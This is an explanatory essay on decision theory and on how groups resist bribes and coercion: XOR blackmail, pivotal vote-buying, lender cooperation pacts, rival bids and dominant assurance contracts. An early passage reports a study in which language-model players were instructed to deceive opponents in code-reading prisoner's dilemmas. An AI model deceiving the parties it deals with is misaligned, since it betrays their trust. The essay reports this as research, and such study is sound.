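All these methods need a reliable way to exchange code. Barasz and colleagues caution that their results have no direct implications for people, who can't read each other nearly as well as programs can, and that the proofs might take impractically long to find.

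Language models can already write programs that take each other's code into account. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperated. The best model was right 88% of the time when the researchers removed comments and informative class names, and 84% when they replaced all the names in the code with meaningless strings.

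In another experiment, a model wrote programs for both players and, over ten matches, could revise each program after reading the opponent's previous code. Versions of the model instructed to deceive their opponents didn't do substantially better than those opponents. But the players met repeatedly, so they may have cooperated for the usual reasons in a repeated game, which makes the experiment weaker evidence about what such programs would do in a single prisoner's dilemma.

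### A letter about termites

EDT has its own weakness, which a stranger can exploit in a case called XOR blackmail, from Soares and Levinstein's paper *Cheating Death in Damascus*. A homeowner hears a rumour that she has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. She then gets a letter from someone who is honest and excellent at predicting people. He says he has investigated the rumour, and that he sent the letter because exactly one of these statements is true:

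- She has no termites, and she will pay him $1,000.
- She has termites, and she won't pay him.

She can conclude that she has no termites if she pays and that she has them if she refuses, so an evidential decision theorist pays $1,000. A causal decision theorist refuses, because paying won't get rid of any termites. An FDT agent also refuses.

Suppose one house in 100 has termites and the letter writer never makes a mistake:

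| | Homeowner who would pay | Homeowner who would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| No termites (99%) | Gets the letter and pays $1,000 | Gets no letter |
| Termites (1%) | Gets no letter and loses $1,000,000 | Gets the letter and loses $1,000,000 |
| Average loss | $10,990 | $10,000 |

Homeowners who would pay have termites as often as everyone else, and they lose an extra $990 on average. Before any letter arrives, an evidential decision theorist would pay up to $990 to commit to refusing, but once she has read the letter, she wants to pay. Oesterheld and Conitzer list this among the cases where EDT's recommendations conflict over time. If the neighbours adopted EDT to resist the developer's bribes, the letter writer could exploit them instead.

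### Rewarding a rival theory

A rule-setter can make any theory look bad by rewarding people who follow a different one. For example, a billionaire could give $1,000 to every causal decision theorist and nothing to anybody else. Evidential decision theorists would end up with less money, but they wouldn't have made a mistake.

Barasz and colleagues similarly point out that for any program, someone can write an opponent that defects against it and cooperates with every other program. No program can therefore do best against every opponent.

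Oesterheld and Conitzer distinguish such penalties from cases where someone gives up money she could have kept. An evidential decision theorist can't get the billionaire's $1,000 by choosing differently. But she could keep the $1,000 she sends to the letter writer, just as a causal decision theorist could keep the dollar he spends on a box.

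## Contracts, rival offers and the manipulator's credibility

Dal Bó's neighbours can also resist the developer without reasoning alike or giving up CDT. They can sign a contract with one another, hope for a rival bid, or doubt that the developer would keep her promise.

### What it takes to back the promise

The developer promises one cent for a yes vote and another $100 if that vote is pivotal. Once the votes are in, paying can no longer influence them, so a developer who follows CDT and hasn't bound herself to pay will keep the $100. Neighbours who foresee this won't expect to receive the $100.

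She can convince them by handing the money to somebody else first. Her debt is largest when the sale passes with no votes to spare, so she needs a reserve of

votes needed × (harm to each voter + token payment)

The table assumes that she makes the offer to everybody and locks up the reserve for a month, which costs her interest at 5% a year:

| Committee | Bribes she expects to pay | Reserve | Interest |
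|---|---|---|---|
| 3 members | $0.03 | $200.02 | $0.83 |
| 101 members | $1.01 | $5,100.51 | $21.25 |
| 1,001 members | $10.01 | $50,105.01 | $208.77 |

The interest costs her more than twenty times as much as the bribes. She could also lose part of the reserve if votes are misrecorded. If all three neighbours vote yes, but each vote has a 1% chance of being recorded as a no, there is a 2.9% chance that exactly two yes votes are recorded. She would then owe $200.02, so this risk costs her $5.88 on average. A committee of 101 needs a bigger reserve, but she would have to spend it only if fifty votes were misrecorded.

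If the neighbours know that she has only $150, two pivotal voters could collect just $75 each and would lose $25 by passing the sale. It is then an equilibrium for one neighbour to take the cent and the other two to vote no, in which case the sale fails. Everybody voting yes is still an equilibrium, so the scheme can work with too small a reserve, but not reliably.

Suppose instead that a neighbour thinks the developer is 90% likely to pay. A pivotal yes vote would then cost her $10 on average, so she takes the cent only if she thinks her chance of being pivotal is below 0.1%. The developer could raise the promise to $112, which is worth just over $100 to her even with that doubt. But if she doubts that the developer has the money, a bigger promise increases her doubt.

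A developer without a reserve might rely on her reputation. If she makes $50 from each sale and breaking her word would end her business, she will pay $200.02 only if doing so protects at least five future sales. But this reputation is hard to earn, because if her scheme works every time, she never has to pay the $100, and even a long record of success doesn't show that she would.

Escrow, in which a third party holds the money until the vote, avoids this problem, but courts are unlikely to enforce a bribe. An automatic contract like the one in the P + epsilon attack works without a court, but it needs a trustworthy record of who voted for what, which may be available on a blockchain but not at a neighbours' meeting.

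### A penalty clause for three neighbours

Suppose each neighbour deposits $110 with a lawyer, who will return it if she votes no and give it to charity if she votes yes. Under the developer's original offer, voting yes now earns a cent and forfeits $110, so all three vote no. To make voting yes dominant again, the developer would have to pay each of them slightly more than $110, or about $330 in total.

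Each neighbour's penalty has to depend on their own vote. If all three lost their deposits whenever the sale passed, a neighbour who wasn't pivotal would still lose nothing by voting yes. The developer could raise the amount she promises pivotal voters to $210 and still expect to pay only three cents.

As in the token trade, causal decision theorists will sign the contract if it takes effect only when everyone signs. The developer could pay one neighbour slightly more than $100 not to sign, but the other two could then sign their own contract, since two votes against the sale would defeat it. With deposits of $150 each, they would keep the price at about $300.

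The neighbours should also require unanimous consent to cancel the contract. If two of the three could cancel it, the developer could make her pivotal offer for the cancellation vote and get rid of the contract for three cents. If all three must agree, each can demand at least $100 for her consent. The sale then goes ahead only if the developer gains more from it than the neighbours lose.

They also need someone to enforce the contract. The lawyer must see how each voted, and a court must be willing to uphold the penalty if one sues to get her deposit back.

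### Creditors who agree not to deal alone

Lenders use a similar contract, called a cooperation agreement, to protect themselves against debt exchanges like Serta's, which favour some lenders over others. *Antitrust Challenges to Cooperation Agreements* (Ellis and Dayton, 2026) explains that members may have to reject any proposal the group hasn't endorsed, and vote for any restructuring it has. The agreements typically also limit how members can sell their loans. Otherwise, a member could get around the agreement by selling to someone free to accept the company's offer.

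SIFMA, a trade association for banks and asset managers, and four other industry groups defended these agreements in a court brief. According to the *Memorandum of Amici Curiae LSTA, Inc., Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association* (2026), the lenders who took part in Serta's exchange stood to recover 79.5% of what they were owed, while the other lenders stood to recover 1.5%.

The brief counts 8 coercive exchanges in 2022, 49 in 2024 and 47 in 2025. It also cites research in which 93% of the borrowers defaulted or went bankrupt within three years of such an exchange. These companies were already in trouble, so that figure doesn't show that the exchanges made things worse.

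In November 2025, the cable company Optimum Communications sued a group of its lenders under antitrust law. It had $26 billion of debt at the time, according to Bloomberg Law's *Altice USA Sues Apollo, Ares, BlackRock Over Cooperation Pact* (2025). Ellis and Dayton report Optimum's allegation that lenders holding up to 99% of its debt had joined a pact that barred them from negotiating with the company individually and made them pay compensation for any breach. Optimum asked for triple damages and a declaration that the pact was void, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Why Lender Co-op Agreements Should Withstand US Antitrust Scrutiny*. If the court declared the pact void, the lenders could no longer rely on the court to enforce the compensation clause.

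Optimum argues that competition between lenders to refinance a company helps price its debt efficiently. The lenders answer that they competed when they made the loans, and that antitrust law doesn't stop them from working together to collect what they are owed. SIFMA adds that Optimum raised more than $4 billion after the pact began, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the lenders shut it out of the credit market.

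*The Antitrust Attack on Co-op Agreements Is a Stunt*, a pro-lender opinion piece in the National Law Review, predicts that courts will continue to allow cooperation agreements but may strike down some of their terms. According to the piece, penalties for dealing separately with the borrower are riskier than an agreement to share information and negotiate together. Losing the penalties would be a problem for lenders who follow CDT, because each might then gain by accepting a better private offer.

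Borrowers can also try to ban such pacts in the original loan contract. According to SIFMA, lenders have rejected nearly all of these clauses, though Optimum got them into deals in November 2025 and January 2026.

The other antitrust suit concerns Selecta, a Swiss vending machine company, and was brought by creditors outside the pact. They say its members used it to negotiate a better deal for themselves. According to Bloomberg's *Selecta’s Majority Creditors Ask Judge to Toss Antitrust Lawsuit*, the members reply that the debt contract let a majority decide, that a Dutch court approved the restructuring, and that all creditors received new debt and shares in proportion to what they were owed. Whichever side is right, a contract among some of the targets protects only those who sign it. In the earlier example, where a company worth 60 owes 30 to each of three lenders, two lenders could use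 a pact to block an unfair exchange or to carry one out against the third.

A pact also can't stop a company from threatening all its lenders at once. Optimum's creditors sued it in September 2026, alleging that it moved assets out of their reach to force them into a worse deal (Neenan, 2026, *Creditors Sue Optimum, Allege Fraudulent Schemes to Address Billions in Debt*). Optimum denies wrongdoing. In November it asked for a 30-day pause in its antitrust case to pursue a settlement (Geoghegan, 2026, *Optimum Eyes Deal In Apollo, BlackRock Debt Antitrust Suit*). It then skipped $76 million of interest due on 1 December while it kept negotiating (Hooke, 2026, *Optimum risks default after missing a $76 million payment*). A settlement could leave the legality of its lenders' pact undecided.

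### When somebody bids against the developer

Suppose a conservation group wants to save the neighbours' green space and offers two cents for every no vote. Without the offer, a neighbour would be one cent better off voting yes, so with it she is one cent better off voting no. All three vote no, and the group saves the land for six cents. But the developer can reply with three cents, and the group can then raise its offer.

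*Vote Buying* (Dekel, Jackson and Wolinsky, 2004) studies two rivals who take turns raising their offers for votes. Each knows the other's budget and pays for votes whether or not they were pivotal. If the voters barely care how they vote, the richer side wins and pays almost nothing. The poorer side doesn't bid because it can see that it will lose, and any bid might leave it paying for a vote that doesn't help.

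In one of their examples, the rivals have 90 and 30 to spend on three voters. If they can only buy votes, the richer side wins without paying anything. But suppose the poorer side can also promise each voter 10 if it wins. The richer side then has to pay 10 to each of two voters. This time the voters gain, although the poorer side loses and pays nothing.

In the model, each side can promise only what it could afford to pay if it won. Dekel and colleagues explain in an earlier draft that a side with almost no money could otherwise drive up its rival's costs with promises it couldn't keep. A small chance of a counting error would also discourage this, because that side might accidentally win.

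The order of bidding also matters. In a model by Groseclose and Snyder, which the draft discusses, each side bids only once. Suppose the second bidder has $60 and needs two votes out of three. The first bidder must pay each voter at least $30, or $90 in total, so that the second can't outbid it for any two votes. On a committee of 101, the total rises to almost $119, about twice the second bidder's budget. Taking turns removes most of the first bidder's disadvantage, because a side that loses a vote can spend the money on another one.

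If both sides can make only promises that depend on the result, the voters' preferences matter more. The developer then wins only if

her budget ≥ her rival's budget + T

where T is the least she would have to promise to win a majority if her rival promised nothing. For the three neighbours, T is about $200, so a conservation group with $50 raises the budget she needs to about $250. If the sale is worth $260 to her and she can spend all of it, she still wins, although the neighbours lose $300.

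Legislators may care about how they vote even when they can't change the result. Dekel and colleagues find that when budgets are large, raising the value one legislator places on a side's position by $1 helps that side only as much as adding 50 cents to its budget. Competition can lead to an efficient result, in which the side with the greater total value to the voters wins, if the voters fund both sides and give more to a side the more they like it. When a developer spends her own money, her budget doesn't depend on what the voters want.

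### Promises between the players

The players could also pay each other. In the token trade, Red and Green can each promise the other slightly more than $100 for giving up a token. Giving up the token then becomes dominant for both, the two payments cancel out, and each ends up with $200.

This doesn't always work. The economists Matthew Jackson and Simon Wilkie showed in 2005 that players can make binding promises to each other and still end up with an inefficient result. To see why, suppose a player who keeps a token while the other gives now gets $350 instead of $300, and all other payoffs stay the same. Giving can now cost a player up to $150, so each promises to pay the other $151 for giving. Both would then give their tokens, and each would end up with $200.

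But Red can do better by changing her promise. She still offers Green $151 if both give, but only $101 if he gives and she keeps. Giving is still dominant for Green. Red now prefers to keep, because she gets $350 and pays Green $101, which leaves her with $249 and him with $101. Their total falls from $400 to $350.

Green can't prevent this by making different promises. Whatever he promises Red, she can cancel it by promising to pay the same amounts back, and then offer him $101 to give while she keeps. This secures her $249. Green can do the same to her, but they can never have more than $400 between them, so they can't both get $249. Whatever promises are in place, at least one of them therefore has a reason to change theirs. To share the $400, they need a joint contract that neither can alter alone.

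### Talking and meeting again

Targets may have no contract and no money for side payments. Suppose a landlord has two tenants, Red and Green. Resisting him costs a tenant 1, and the tenants stop him only if both resist.

If the landlord demands 2 each from Red and Green, both resisting is an equilibrium, and so is both paying. Red resists only if she thinks Green is at least 50% likely to join her, so talking might help. The landlord can get the same total of 4 by taking 6 from Red and giving 2 of it to Green. Green then does better by not resisting, whatever Red does, so Red can't rely on Green's promise to help if Green cares only about her own payoff. Landeo and Spier's experiments on exclusive contracts showed the same contrast, with talk reducing exclusion when sellers had to make equal offers.

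Repetition can help Green and Red if either might be the next victim. Suppose the landlord picks his victim at random each month, and the tenants always resist together until one of them fails to. Helping Red costs Green 3, because she pays 1 and gives up her 2. If cooperation broke down, Green would lose an average of 2 in each later month, instead of the 1 she pays to resist. Cooperation therefore saves her 1 a month, so she helps if she expects more than three further months. For that, the chance that each month is followed by another must be more than 75%.

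The landlord can avoid this by always favouring Green, who then faces no future losses. Red would have to pay her to resist. If Red promises her 4 for successful resistance, Green ends up with 3 instead of 2, and Red loses 5 instead of 6.

### Using the same promise to pay for a playground

In 1998, the economist Alex Tabarrok proposed a way to fund public goods with a promise much like the developer's. A public good is something people can use whether or not they paid for it.

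Suppose a playground costs $600 and is worth $100 to each of ten residents. An entrepreneur asks each resident to sign a contract to pay $70, and will build the playground only if all ten sign. Under an ordinary assurance contract, nobody pays if anyone refuses. A resident who expects another to refuse therefore has no reason to sign, so everybody refusing is an equilibrium.

In Tabarrok's dominant assurance contract, the entrepreneur also promises a bonus, say $5, to everyone who signs if the project fails:

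| The other nine residents | She refuses | She signs |
|---|---|---|
| All sign | $0 | $30 |
| At least one refuses | $0 | $5 |

Signing is now dominant, so ten causal decision theorists all sign. The entrepreneur collects $700, builds the playground and keeps $100 without paying any bonuses. The $5 breaks the tie in the second row, as the developer's cent broke the ties in the neighbours' vote. Here, though, each resident ends up $30 better off.

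The entrepreneur needs a reserve of only $45, because at most nine people can sign a contract that fails. She might have to spend it if someone doesn't want a playground. If each resident independently has a 5% chance of not wanting one and refusing to sign, all ten sign about 60% of the time. On average, the entrepreneur pays about $18 in bonuses and still makes a profit of about $42.

She could allow for one refusal by building the playground if nine residents sign, since $630 would still cover the cost. But a resident who expected all nine others to sign would then refuse and use the playground for free, so signing would no longer be dominant. Everybody refusing still wouldn't be an equilibrium, because any of them could sign and collect $5, but the residents would have to settle which of them didn't pay.
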